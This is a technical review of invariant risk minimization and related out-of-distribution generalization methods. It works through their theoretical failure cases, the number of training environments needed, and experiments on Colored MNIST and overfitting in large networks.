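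Adding environments can still change which of the allowed predictors has the lowest training risk. The colour-using predictor has a loss of about $0.25 - 0.165b$, against 0.18 for the invariant one, so scalar IRM selects it whenever the average $\beta$ is below about 0.29. The two training environments average 0.225. Adding one in which colour is useless ($\beta = 0.5$) raises the average to 0.317, and scalar IRM then selects the invariant predictor. If the average is above about 0.71, it selects the mirror image, which uses colour in reverse. New environments therefore help only if they weaken the correlation enough, however many are added.

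Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ from zero makes the predictor worse here: the solution of IRMv1 moves smoothly from ERM's predictor to scalar IRM's, relying more and more on colour.

### Two invariant predictors with different risks

Solving IRM exactly would avoid this failure, but it can still select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two inputs that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. For $X_1$, each value has probability 1/3. For $X_2$, the values −1 and 1 each have probability $1/3 - \theta$, and 0 has the remaining probability, where $\theta$ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Given both inputs, the average label changes with $\theta$, and enumerating all the sets of input values confirms that no invariant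 predictor can use both.

IRM therefore has to choose between $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$, whose losses are

$$R^e(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad R^e(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, $X_2$ has the lower loss in each of them and IRM selects it. But $X_2$ is informative only when it isn't zero, and as $\theta$ approaches 1/3 it is almost always zero. Its loss then approaches 0.5, the loss of a predictor that always outputs zero. A laboratory test could behave like this if its positive and negative results meant the same in every hospital, while one hospital's machine returned "inconclusive" for nearly every patient.

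In this example, the choice worsens worst-case performance by only 0.03, so the example proves that the problem can occur but not that it is often serious. More training environments with negative $\theta$ would not change the choice, since both predictors are truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues point out that $X_1$ would be selected by a stricter rule, which requires the joint distribution of label and representation to be the same in every environment, but no representation can meet that rule if label frequencies differ between environments. They conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the full set of environments.

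### Small errors in the data

The examples so far assume that the learner has access to the exact distribution in each environment. With a finite sample, the measured relation between digit and label will differ slightly between environments even if the true relation is the same.

Kamath and colleagues take three environments with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where both IRM and scalar IRM find the invariant predictor. When they imitate sampling error by changing the pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$ slightly, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), scalar IRM returns the zero predictor. A predictor that uses only the digit needs a weight of 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third, so no single weight fits all three exactly. An error of 0.005 in $\alpha$ is normal, since it is the standard error with 7,500 images.

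Extra environments do harm here. The first two altered environments alone give two equations for two weights, and these still have a solution, with a weight of about 0.40 on the digit and −0.08 on the colour. The third environment adds an equation that this solution does not satisfy.

IRMv1 can tolerate such errors up to a point because its penalty doesn't have to reach zero. For small $\lambda$, Kamath and colleagues get similar results with the exact and the altered environments. As $\lambda$ grows, the altered environments abruptly give the zero predictor. In a numerical solution of the two-weight problem, this change occurs at a $\lambda$ of roughly 10,000. In the three-variable example, a $\lambda$ of 100,000 was still too small to remove the effect of $Y$ completely, so a weight that is too small for one problem can be large enough to give the zero predictor in another.

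In principle, $\lambda$ should grow with the amount of data, but slowly enough that sampling error never dominates. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$. They also suggest relaxing IRM's own constraint so that the shared classifier only has to come within some $\varepsilon$ of the lowest risk in each environment, but they leave open how to implement this.

### What happened with neural networks

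The two-bit model only partly predicts how real networks fail. Kamath and colleagues coloured MNIST digits with $\alpha = 0.1$, using $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$ for training, and trained the fully connected network of the original experiment 100 times with random settings and squared loss. At $\beta = 0.9$, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 had lost the clear advantage it showed at $\alpha = 0.25$ but was not worse than ERM. For both methods, the run with the lowest training objective had about the same test loss as always predicting zero.

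The results may differ from theory because the network misreads some digits, the penalty is computed from a sample, or training stops before it reaches the minimum of the objective. Kamath and colleagues also tried a network with separate branches for the greyscale image and the colour, which is closer to having two separate bits. The disadvantage of IRMv1 was easier to see there, especially when they swapped the roles to make colour the invariant feature. It was generally less visible with logistic loss.

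*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* later reran the experiment with the same two training environments and did find that IRMv1 performed worse than ERM, measured by accuracy instead of loss.

| Measure | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 83.1 | 76.9 | 84.2 |
| Gap between best and worst environment (points) | 13.8 | 27.7 | 11.0 |

This result agrees in direction with the two-bit model, but the failure in that model cannot fully explain it, because there ERM and scalar IRM are both 90% accurate in every environment. A likely explanation is that the networks were unsure of some badly written digits, and that IRMv1 misclassified more of them once the colour reversed because it relied more on colour. The paper gives no standard deviations for this comparison. It also names only $\beta = 0.9$ as the test environment, so it is unclear which environments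 the averages and gaps cover.

### Better training and wider tests

BLOC-IRM, the third method in the table, is that paper's modification of the IRM game, and its main purpose is to replace the game's ensemble of classifiers with a single one. It repeats three steps:

1. Each environment's classifier takes one gradient step on that environment's data.
2. The method averages the classifiers into one and gives every environment this copy.
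3. The representation takes a gradient step to lower the total risk plus a penalty on the averaged classifier's squared gradient in each environment.

The third step is needed because an average of classifiers that each suit one environment may suit none of them.

On the original Colored MNIST problem, BLOC-IRM averaged 69.5% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best of seven existing methods and 73.4% for ERM on greyscale images. In the failure case it was about one point better than ERM, an advantage the paper calls "not strong enough".

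In theory, we should expect no more than that if the classifiers are linear. A linear classifier on an unrestricted representation allows the same predictors as a scalar one, because the network can compute the colour-using output as a feature and pass it to the classifier. Only a nonlinear classifier can make the constraint stricter. BLOC-IRM permits one, but its penalty still measures only the gradient with respect to that classifier's parameters.

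The paper's other recommendations improve training and measurement. On Colored MNIST, small batches helped more than special techniques for large batches. The average accuracy of the seven existing methods was 67.0% with the original full-batch training, 67.6% with the best of three such techniques, and 68.4% with small batches. But small batches only help training find a good minimum of the objective. When that minimum uses colour, as in the failure case, better optimisation should bring the network closer to the wrong predictor.

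The paper also recommends testing in 19 environments, with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.95, instead of only at 0.9. This changed the ranking of methods on the original problem. At $\beta = 0.9$ the IRM game was best, Fishr second and IRMv1 last. Below about 0.4 the order reversed, and over all 19 environments IRMv1 had the highest average, 67.1%, though Fishr was less than 0.1 points behind. Testing only at $\beta = 0.9$ cannot show whether a method that does well there is using colour in reverse, as it may be.

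Measuring only accuracy would miss the failure in the two-bit model even across 19 environments, because scalar IRM's predictor is 90% accurate in all of them. The failure shows in its loss, which rises from about 0.12 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 0.38 at $\beta = 0.9$, while the invariant predictor's loss stays at 0.18.

### The total-variation version

Lai and Wang change the penalty itself. In their total-variation reading of IRMv1, the environments correspond to different values of the classifier $w$. Squaring the gradients, they argue, removes noise but does not preserve sharp boundaries. In image processing, a penalty on the absolute size of the gradient favours pictures made of flat patches with clean edges. By analogy, it should favour a risk that stays flat across environments. If $g_e$ is the gradient in environment $e$, the two penalties are

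$$\text{IRMv1: } \operatorname{mean}_e\big(g_e^2\big), \qquad \text{total-variation version: } \big(\operatorname{mean}_e |g_e|\big)^2.$$

If the gradients in two environments are 0.2 and 0, the first penalty is 0.02 and the new one is 0.01. If both gradients are 0.1, both penalties are 0.01. The new penalty depends on the total size of the gradients but not on how they are spread over the environments. The absolute value has no derivative at zero, so Lai and Wang derive a substitute for the ordinary gradient to use there in training.

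This does not fix the failure in the two-bit model. Both penalties are zero exactly when every $g_e$ is zero, which is true for the colour-using predictor. With a large $\lambda$, the new version therefore allows the same predictors as scalar IRM and selects the same one.

The experiments also give only modest support. The total-variation version raised IRM's worst-environment accuracy in all six simulated settings with known environments, by between 0.2 and 2.2 points, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation across ten runs. When models were trained on older houses and used to predict the prices of newer ones, the total-variation version cut IRM's mean squared error from 0.82 to 0.44, which only matched ERM.

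Lai and Wang also prove that their objective can equal the worst-case risk over all environments, but only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ varies with the representation. For a given representation, $\lambda$ must equal the gap between the worst-case and average risks, divided by the penalty, so computing it requires already knowing the worst-case risk.

The theorem also assumes that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier. In the two-bit model, the environment changes the data while the classifier remains fixed at 1, so the colour-using predictor can have zero penalty in every environment even though its risk varies widely. A sequel, *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), lists a related condition for the total-variation reading, that the feature extractor is uncorrelated with the environment. Lai and Wang defend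 this condition by saying that they intend to learn an invariant feature extractor. The condition therefore describes the result of successful training and isn't evidence that training will succeed.

Finally, Lai and Wang require the training set to include every environment that can occur, so that the result carries over to new environments. They propose enlarging the training set with combinations of the observed environments, such as a landscape that is half grass and half desert, but accept that grass and desert alone would do little to prepare a model for outer space.

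## How many environments does a guarantee need?

If the training set had to include every possible environment, as Lai and Wang require, there would be no new ones left to generalise to. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a limited number can be enough. In their theorem, the label is a linear function of its causes plus independent noise. The input is a linear mixture of those causes and other variables, which may depend on the noise. It has $d$ dimensions, and the representation has rank $r$, which means that it keeps $r$ independent linear combinations of them. The theorem asks for more than

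$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments in "linear general position", a condition that stops them from being too alike. A predictor that is invariant in all of them is then invariant in every environment that the same equations can produce.

The proof works by counting dimensions. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of a predictor's squared error in environment $e$ with respect to its $d$ weights. If the classifier is optimal given the representation, changing the weights along the $r$ directions that the representation keeps cannot lower the error, so each $g_e$ must lie in the $d - r$ dimensions that the representation discards. General position requires the gradients of any non-causal predictor to span more than $d - r$ dimensions, so only the causal predictor can satisfy this condition.

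For an input with ten dimensions, the formula gives these numbers:

| Rank $r$ | $d - r + d/r$ | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

A representation that keeps more of the input needs fewer environments. But the rank-10 representation in the last row discards nothing, so it doesn't help remove spurious features. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and a representation of rank 1, the theorem requires 1,568 environments.

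Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that covariance matrices chosen at random satisfy general position with probability one. But real environments may differ in only a few ways, and then the condition can fail. In the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the environments differ only in the variance $s$. For the predictor that always outputs zero, the gradient is a multiple of $(1, 2)$ whatever $s$ is. The gradients never span two dimensions, so the theorem does not apply at rank 1, however many values of $s$ there are. Yet two values were enough for IRM to find the causal predictor there, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic. They hoped to extend it to nonlinear representations by showing that each new environment removes one degree of freedom, but could not find a suitable version of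 general position.

### A threshold in a Gaussian model

The theorem does not establish what happens with too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answer this for a model in which the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and determines the means of two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

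For each label, the invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment. The mean and variance of the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ depend on the environment. The learner receives a mixture of both groups of features, with unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments.

If the mixture and the representation are linear and the number of environments $E$ exceeds the number of spurious dimensions $d_e$, then, apart from degenerate cases, every useful predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores $z_e$. If instead $E \leq d_e$ and the environments' spurious means are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses $z_e$ and has a lower risk than the best predictor based on $z_c$ alone. IRM selects the lowest-risk predictor that satisfies the constraint, so in this case it chooses one that uses spurious features.

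A case with two spurious dimensions shows how this happens. Let all variances be 1, let the labels be equally frequent, and let the spurious means be $(1, 0)$ in one training environment and $(0, 1)$ in the other. Each spurious feature is informative in one environment and useless in the other. But the combination

$$t = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

has mean $0.71y$ and variance 1 in both. Its relation to the label is exactly the same in the two environments, so no method that compares only this relation can reject it. Suppose there is also one invariant feature, with mean $y$ and variance 1. It predicts the label correctly 84% of the time on its own and 89% of the time together with $t$, so IRM uses both.

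If the spurious mean is $(-1, -1)$ in a new environment, the mean of $t$ becomes $-1.41y$, and on average its contribution exactly cancels that of the invariant feature. The accuracy of IRM's predictor falls to 50%, while the invariant feature alone would still give 84%.

A third training environment with spurious mean $(-1, 0)$ prevents this, because $t$ has mean $-0.71y$ there. No other combination of the spurious features can replace $t$. With equal variances, a combination with weights $(p_1, p_2)$ must have the same mean in all three environments, so $p_1 = p_2 = -p_1$, and both weights are zero. Adding the invariant feature does not help, because its mean is the same in every environment.

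Whether a third environment rules out $t$ depends on its position. At $(2, -1)$, which is further from the origin than either of the others, $t$ again has mean $0.71y$ and survives. The same is true at every point on the line through the first two means. At $(0.5, 0.4)$, just off that line, the mean is $0.64y$. Unlimited data would reveal the difference, but a finite sample would need about 3,600 examples per environment for the difference to reach three standard errors.

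A spurious combination can also pass when the variances are unequal. The best weight on a combination is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, so a spurious combination passes if its mean grows in proportion to the variance. Rosenfeld and colleagues show how to construct one whenever the training means are linearly independent.

Such a combination may be informative enough that a predictor using no invariant features beats the best invariant predictor. If the invariant feature in the example had mean $0.5y$, a predictor using only that feature would be right 69% of the time, compared with 76% for one using only $t$. In simulated examples, Rosenfeld and colleagues find that this can happen until the number of environments reaches roughly the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones.

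They also trained predictors with IRM on data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious features allowed almost 100% as long as their means did not reverse. Over five runs, IRM performed much like ERM with up to six environments and failed badly when the spurious means reversed. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor, as it occasionally did with exactly six. Training was unstable, however, and often ended at the ERM solution until they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

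At the ideal rank of 3, the formula of Arjovsky and colleagues would require more than nine environments for this problem instead of more than six. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that IRM's objective does not determine the rank of the representation, so the older theorem gives no guarantee for the predictor that IRM selects. Their threshold avoids the rank but depends on $d_e$, which nobody can count in a real dataset. The camera-trap experiment in the first section had ten training locations, so even if its pictures followed the linear Gaussian model, the guarantee would cover at most nine spurious dimensions. Those nine would have to account for vegetation, lighting, camera type and everything else that varies by place.

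### A predictor that changes its behaviour elsewhere

No comparable number of environments gives a guarantee for nonlinear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that is invariant on almost all the training data but behaves like the ERM predictor almost everywhere else.

In the simpler version of the theorem, every spurious variance is 1. The construction centres a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_e}$, for some $\epsilon > 1$, on each training mean $\mu_e$ and another on its mirror image $-\mu_e$. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and adds the spurious features outside them. The final classifier gives the spurious features the weights they would have under ERM.

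In many dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean. With 1,000 spurious dimensions that distance is about 31.6, and with $\epsilon = 1.5$ the radius is 38.7, so the balls contain almost everything. The fraction of training data outside them is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right) = e^{-31.25} \approx 3 \times 10^{-14}.$$

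A training set would need more than $10^{13}$ examples before one was likely to fall outside. The bound on the probability that an example falls outside is 4% with 100 spurious dimensions and 73% with ten, so the argument requires many spurious dimensions.

The penalty in IRMv1 cannot exclude this predictor. Only the exceptional examples contribute to the gradient, so the squared gradient shrinks roughly as $p_\epsilon^2$, while the reduction in risk from using spurious features shrinks only as $p_\epsilon$. For any fixed penalty weight, this predictor will therefore often have a lower objective value than the invariant one if there are enough spurious dimensions.

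The balls cover very little of the space outside the training environments. If a new environment's spurious mean is at distance 30 from every training mean and mirror image, a shift of about one standard deviation per dimension, the squared distance from a new example to the nearest centre is typically 1,900 or more, while the squared radius is 1,500. Practically every example therefore falls outside the balls, where the predictor gives the same prediction as ERM. The theorem requires a somewhat larger shift. It also shows that the error rate can exceed 97% if the new mean points far enough in the opposite direction to the training means, provided that ERM's weights suit each training environment reasonably well. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of the risks.

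The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training finds it. On any realistic dataset, this predictor and the invariant predictor make the same predictions for every training example, so neither the loss nor the penalty can distinguish them. Which of the two a trained network resembles depends on its architecture and on how gradient descent determines its behaviour in regions without data. There is no obvious mechanism that would lead a network to learn a set of balls in 1,000 dimensions and switch rules at their edges, but nothing ensures that it stays invariant in regions without data either. A guarantee for nonlinear models therefore needs an assumption about the environments or the network that is not part of IRM's objective.

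Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lies. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that the failure would not occur if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments, but they expect ERM to do just as well in that case. That may be right if the environments include the full range of relations between spurious features and labels. Overlapping inputs are a weaker condition, though. In Colored MNIST, both colours occur with both classes of digit in every environment, and ERM still relies on colour.

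### Environments that vary smoothly

Kamath and colleagues' guarantee requires far fewer environments when the inputs overlap in this way. They assume finitely many possible inputs and labels, and a parameter $\theta$ that determines the distribution in each environment. In the two-bit model, for example, $\theta$ is the error rate of the colour.

It is not enough for environments to vary continuously with $\theta$. Suppose colour predicts the label with 80% accuracy for every $\theta$ up to 1/4 and then gradually becomes less accurate. Colour would appear invariant across training environments from the whole range below 1/4, even if there were infinitely many of them.

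The stronger assumption is that each probability is an analytic function of $\theta$, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function cannot stay constant over an interval and then start to change. For a given representation, the average label at each value is therefore either the same for all $\theta$ or different for almost any two environments. A representation can group finitely many inputs in only finitely many ways (15 for the four inputs of the two-bit model). With probability one, two randomly chosen environments are therefore enough to detect every non-invariant representation.

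This does not contradict the Gaussian threshold, even though Gaussian probabilities are analytic functions of the means, because the Gaussian model has infinitely many representations. Two random environments will rule out any particular combination of spurious features chosen in advance. But with two spurious dimensions and equal variances, they never rule out the combination perpendicular to the difference between their means. With finitely many representations it is enough to rule out each one separately, but here the learner can choose that combination after seeing the environments.

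The proof for the scalar test behind IRMv1 requires a set of environments with positive measure, such as a whole interval of values of $\theta$, because the test has to exclude a continuum of predictors even when the inputs are finite. Two environments are enough in the two-bit model, so the general requirement may be stricter than necessary. Finding all the right invariances also does not ensure a good choice among them, as the failures in the previous section showed.

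Digital images have a finite number of possible values, but the number is so large that this finiteness helps little. Also, even if two environments differ with probability one, the difference may be tiny, and detecting it may take an enormous sample.

### Samples and environments

More data from the same environments improves the estimate of each environment's distribution but does not add a new distribution. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) analyse the number of examples and the number of environments together. They allow for sampling error by relaxing the gradient constraint, so that the average squared gradient must be at most $\epsilon$, and ask how many examples this version needs.

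One guarantee covers data from linear or polynomial equations in which some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. With $n$ input dimensions and polynomials of degree $p$, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to $n^p$. For ten inputs, that is about ten environments in the linear case and 1,000 for cubic equations, leaving constants aside. With that many environments, the IRM predictor comes within a distance of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the desired one after seeing on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, so getting ten times closer takes 10,000 times as much data. ERM stays biased in this setting however much data it gets.

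Under covariate shift, where the label has the same relation to the whole input everywhere, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor. For a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models and a failure probability $\delta$, the bound for ERM is

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $\nu$ is how far the risk may exceed the minimum. With a million models, $L = 1$, $\nu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives about 1.4 million examples. IRM's bound is the larger of two numbers, one nearly identical to this and another that depends on the slack $\epsilon$. Since these are upper bounds, they can't prove that one method needs less data than the other, and Ahuja and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

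Their experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST agree with this. In three versions, colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both, and IRM did much better than ERM in a new environment. In the fourth, the association between colour and digit came only from how the images were selected, and the two methods performed about equally.

### When the invariant features contain everything

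That fourth version resembles ordinary image datasets. People usually label a photograph by looking at the animal, so the background adds no information about the label once the animal is visible. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call the invariant features fully informative in this case, in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In the original Colored MNIST, these features are only partly informative, because a quarter of the labels are wrong and the colour usually matches the label even when the label is wrong. Blurred photographs could be similar if annotators used the background to guess the animal.

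IRM and ERM both fail on the version with fully informative features, although in theory they approach the right predictor with unlimited data. This is probably because images in which colour and digit disagree are rare, so a network can lower its training risk a long way before it has to classify them correctly.

Ahuja and colleagues also give an example in which more data and more environments are no help at all. An invariant feature $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals it exactly. A spurious feature $x_2$, also 0 or 1, agrees with $x_1$ more than half the time, at a rate that depends on the environment. A linear classifier predicts 1 if

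$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \ge \tfrac12(w_1 + w_2).$$

Every classifier with $w_1 > |w_2|$ classifies all four combinations of the inputs correctly. It has zero error in every training environment, so no other classifier can do better, and IRM's constraint holds when the loss is the error rate. With this loss, IRM cannot distinguish the weights $(1, 0.9)$ from $(1, 0)$, even with infinitely many such environments.

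The two classifiers differ once $x_2$ takes a new value. At $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$, the first computes 2.7, which is above its threshold of 0.95, and wrongly predicts 1. With a smaller weight on $x_2$, the same error appears at a larger value of $x_2$. For weights $(1, 0.1)$, that value is 5.5.

Linear regression suffers less from this problem, because numerical labels determine the slopes, whereas class labels only show which side of a boundary each example lies on. Suppose that two invariant features $a$ and $b$ vary independently in training, with $a$ between 1 and 2 for one class and between −2 and −1 for the other, and $b$ always between −1 and 1. The rules $a > 0$ and $a + 0.9b > 0$ agree on all of this data but disagree at $a = 1$, $b = -3$. If either could be the true rule, no algorithm can determine which from the training data. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that no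 method can guarantee success in linear classification without an assumption that the invariant features stay within the region covered in training.

Even with suitable assumptions about overlap, invariance alone does not distinguish between weights such as $(1, 0.9)$ and $(1, 0)$. Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a constraint that favours representations carrying less information. If the representation is the weighted sum itself, weights $(1, 0)$ give a sum that takes two values and carries one bit. With weights $(1, 0.9)$, the sum takes four values and carries about 1.47 bits if the features agree 90% of the time. Both have zero error, so the bottleneck favours $(1, 0)$, which ignores $x_2$.

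In this example the bottleneck is enough by itself, and adding it to ERM would have the same result. Invariance becomes necessary when the spurious feature contains extra information about the label, because compressing that feature away would then raise the training risk. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with invariance works in both cases under their assumptions on overlap. The bottleneck could do harm by removing a feature that duplicates another in training but becomes important later.

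### Comparing whole distributions

IRM uses only the relationship between the label and the representation. In the Gaussian model, a learner can also compare the distribution of inputs within each class across environments. If two environments have spurious variances of 1 and 4, any combination of invariant features has the same within-class variance in both, while the variance of any combination that contains a spurious feature differs. Subtracting one within-class covariance matrix from the other therefore identifies the invariant combinations exactly, even with 1,000 spurious dimensions. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses class means and covariances in this way.

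This shortcut works only if the variances change. In the example with spurious means $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both variances were 1, so the covariance matrices are identical and comparing them rules out nothing. The class means still differ, but they rule out only combinations along that difference, and $t$ is not one of them.

The shortcut is also less powerful if some spurious variances rise while others fall. Suppose one spurious feature has variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and another has variance 2 and then 1. Their sum and their difference each have variance 3 in both environments, so each passes. But a representation that kept both could recover the original features, whose variances change. In general, when the difference between the covariance matrices has no zero eigenvalues on the spurious features, a representation in which every combination passes can keep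 at most half of the spurious dimensions. A new pair of environments can halve what remains, so ten pairs would reduce 1,000 dimensions to no more than one. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee of this kind, in which the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions.

Needing fewer environments depends on a stronger assumption, that the invariant features have the same distribution within each class in every environment. The Gaussian model satisfies this assumption by construction. The smoking and lung cancer example from the fourth section violates it, so matching feature distributions within classes would discard smoking however many hospitals were included.

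### Claims without a number

In recent work, Fokoué states the guarantee without such conditions, claiming that any solution to IRM's objective recovers the causal features given "sufficient environment diversity". Diversity here means that the environments "span the do-distribution", the distribution under interventions, but the proposition gives no number of environments and no limit on the representation. For the proof, Fokoué cites a Theorem 1 in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, but that paper's result about new environments is Theorem 9, which applies only to linear representations and requires the minimum number of environments described above.

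The omission matters because IRM selects spurious features in the Gaussian model when there are too few environments. That model fits Fokoué's causal framework, since its spurious features are effects of the label. For nonlinear representations, the construction with balls implies that the claim could hold only if the training environments came close to covering the possible ones.

Fokoué illustrates the claim with a pneumonia detector and two hospitals, one with higher-resolution equipment and the other with younger patients, and concludes that IRM will identify the anatomical features. But image resolution and patient age are already two spurious dimensions, so under the linear Gaussian model IRM would need at least three hospitals. With only two, it could rely on a combination of resolution and age that happens to predict pneumonia equally well in both.

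## Why does invariance training often fail in large neural networks?

Most of the guarantees in the previous section assume unlimited data, but real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit every label in them, including the wrong ones. Once it does, the invariance penalty is close to zero even if the network relies on spurious features.

We can see this in the logistic loss. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and an output $f$, let $m = yf$ be the margin, which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. If we multiply the output by a constant $w$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $-m/(1+e^{m})$ at $w = 1$. IRMv1 averages this derivative over the examples in each environment and squares the result. The table assumes that every training example has the same margin and uses the penalty weight $\lambda$ from the original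 Colored MNIST run, about 91,257.

| Margin | Loss | Size of derivative | $\lambda \times$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 6,600 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 102 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.019 |
| 20 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ |

These values do not depend on how the network reaches its margins, so they are the same even if it relies on colour and memorises the exceptions. Beyond a margin of about 1.28, the penalty shrinks as the margin grows, so a network that already fits its data can lower the penalty just by becoming more confident. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) shows more formally that IRMv1 favours large margins when a linear model can separate the training data.

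The full version of IRM has the same problem. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves that every network with zero training loss solves it. The loss cannot go below zero, so the shared classifier is already optimal in every training environment. V-REx fails too, because the training risks are all zero and therefore equal.

Many predictors besides the invariant one can have zero error on a finite training set, so a network that fits its training data perfectly may not have learned the invariant one. Arjovsky and colleagues had been more hopeful about fitting the training data perfectly.

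### What happens on Colored MNIST

Lin and colleagues trained an ordinary ERM network on Colored MNIST and computed the V-REx penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the network learned colour, then fell to almost zero as it memorised the images. At that point, 60% to 70% of the network's test predictions were still vulnerable to a change of colour. The penalty vanished sooner in larger networks and with less data. When they trained with invariance penalties, the penalties also fell to zero while 20% to 40% of predictions were still vulnerable.

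The original experiment largely avoided this problem, because IRM's training accuracy was only 70.8% on 50,000 images. Lin and colleagues used a network of similar size, with 390 hidden units, and reduced the number of images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
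| V-REx | 69.1 | 63.4 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| ERM without the colour | 72.5 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

With 10,000 images, IRMv1 and V-REx are less accurate than guessing. Making the network larger also lowers accuracy. With the same 10,000 images, the accuracy of V-REx fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units.

The usual remedies for overfitting did not solve the problem. When Lin and colleagues made weight decay, which penalises large weights, ten times stronger, IRMv1's accuracy rose from 35.6% to 49.8%. Early stopping brought it to 50.7%. Random guessing would score 50%, so these networks no longer relied on colour in the test images, but they did not recognise the digits either.

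### Choosing among perfect fits

Some of the networks that fit every label may still ignore the spurious feature, and a better method might be able to select one of them. Wald and colleagues prove that in some problems no method can. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

The "core" direction $\mu_c$ has the same relationship to the label in every environment. The spurious direction $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to $\mu_c$, and its strength $\theta$ varies between environments, from −1 to 1. The input has more dimensions than there are training examples, so a linear classifier can fit every example.

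An example shows why fitting them is harmful. Suppose two hospitals contribute 100 patients each, with $\theta = 1$ at the first and $\theta = 0.5$ at the second. The input has a million dimensions, each with a noise variance of one millionth, and the squared lengths of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are 0.001 and 0.005. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the averages of $yx$ at the two hospitals. The table gives the average score $y\langle w, x\rangle$ for two ways of combining them. A positive score means the prediction is correct, and individual scores typically differ from these averages by 0.0002 or less.

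| Classifier | Training patients, first hospital | Training patients, second hospital | New patients, $\theta = 1$ | New patients, $\theta = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1 + w_2$ | 0.0195 | 0.0158 | 0.0095 | −0.0055 |
| $w_2 - 0.5\,w_1$ | −0.0045 | 0.0105 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The first classifier fits all 200 training patients but misclassifies nearly every new patient when the spurious relation reverses. The second classifies nearly all new patients correctly whatever $\theta$ is, but misclassifies every training patient from the first hospital. Subtracting half of $w_1$ cancels the spurious direction, but it also subtracts part of each of those patients' own noise, which largely determines a training patient's score in so many dimensions. Fitting the first hospital's patients requires adding their inputs instead, which brings back the spurious direction.

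The direction $\mu_c$ would fit all 200 patients and ignore the spurious feature, but the sample contains too little information to find it. The theorem covers every method that separates the training data by at least some fixed margin, which may be very small. For suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, such a method is wrong at least half the time in the worst environment, with probability at least 99%. In the same problem, a method that does not have to fit every example can make the error in the worst environment as small as desired, again with probability at least 99%.

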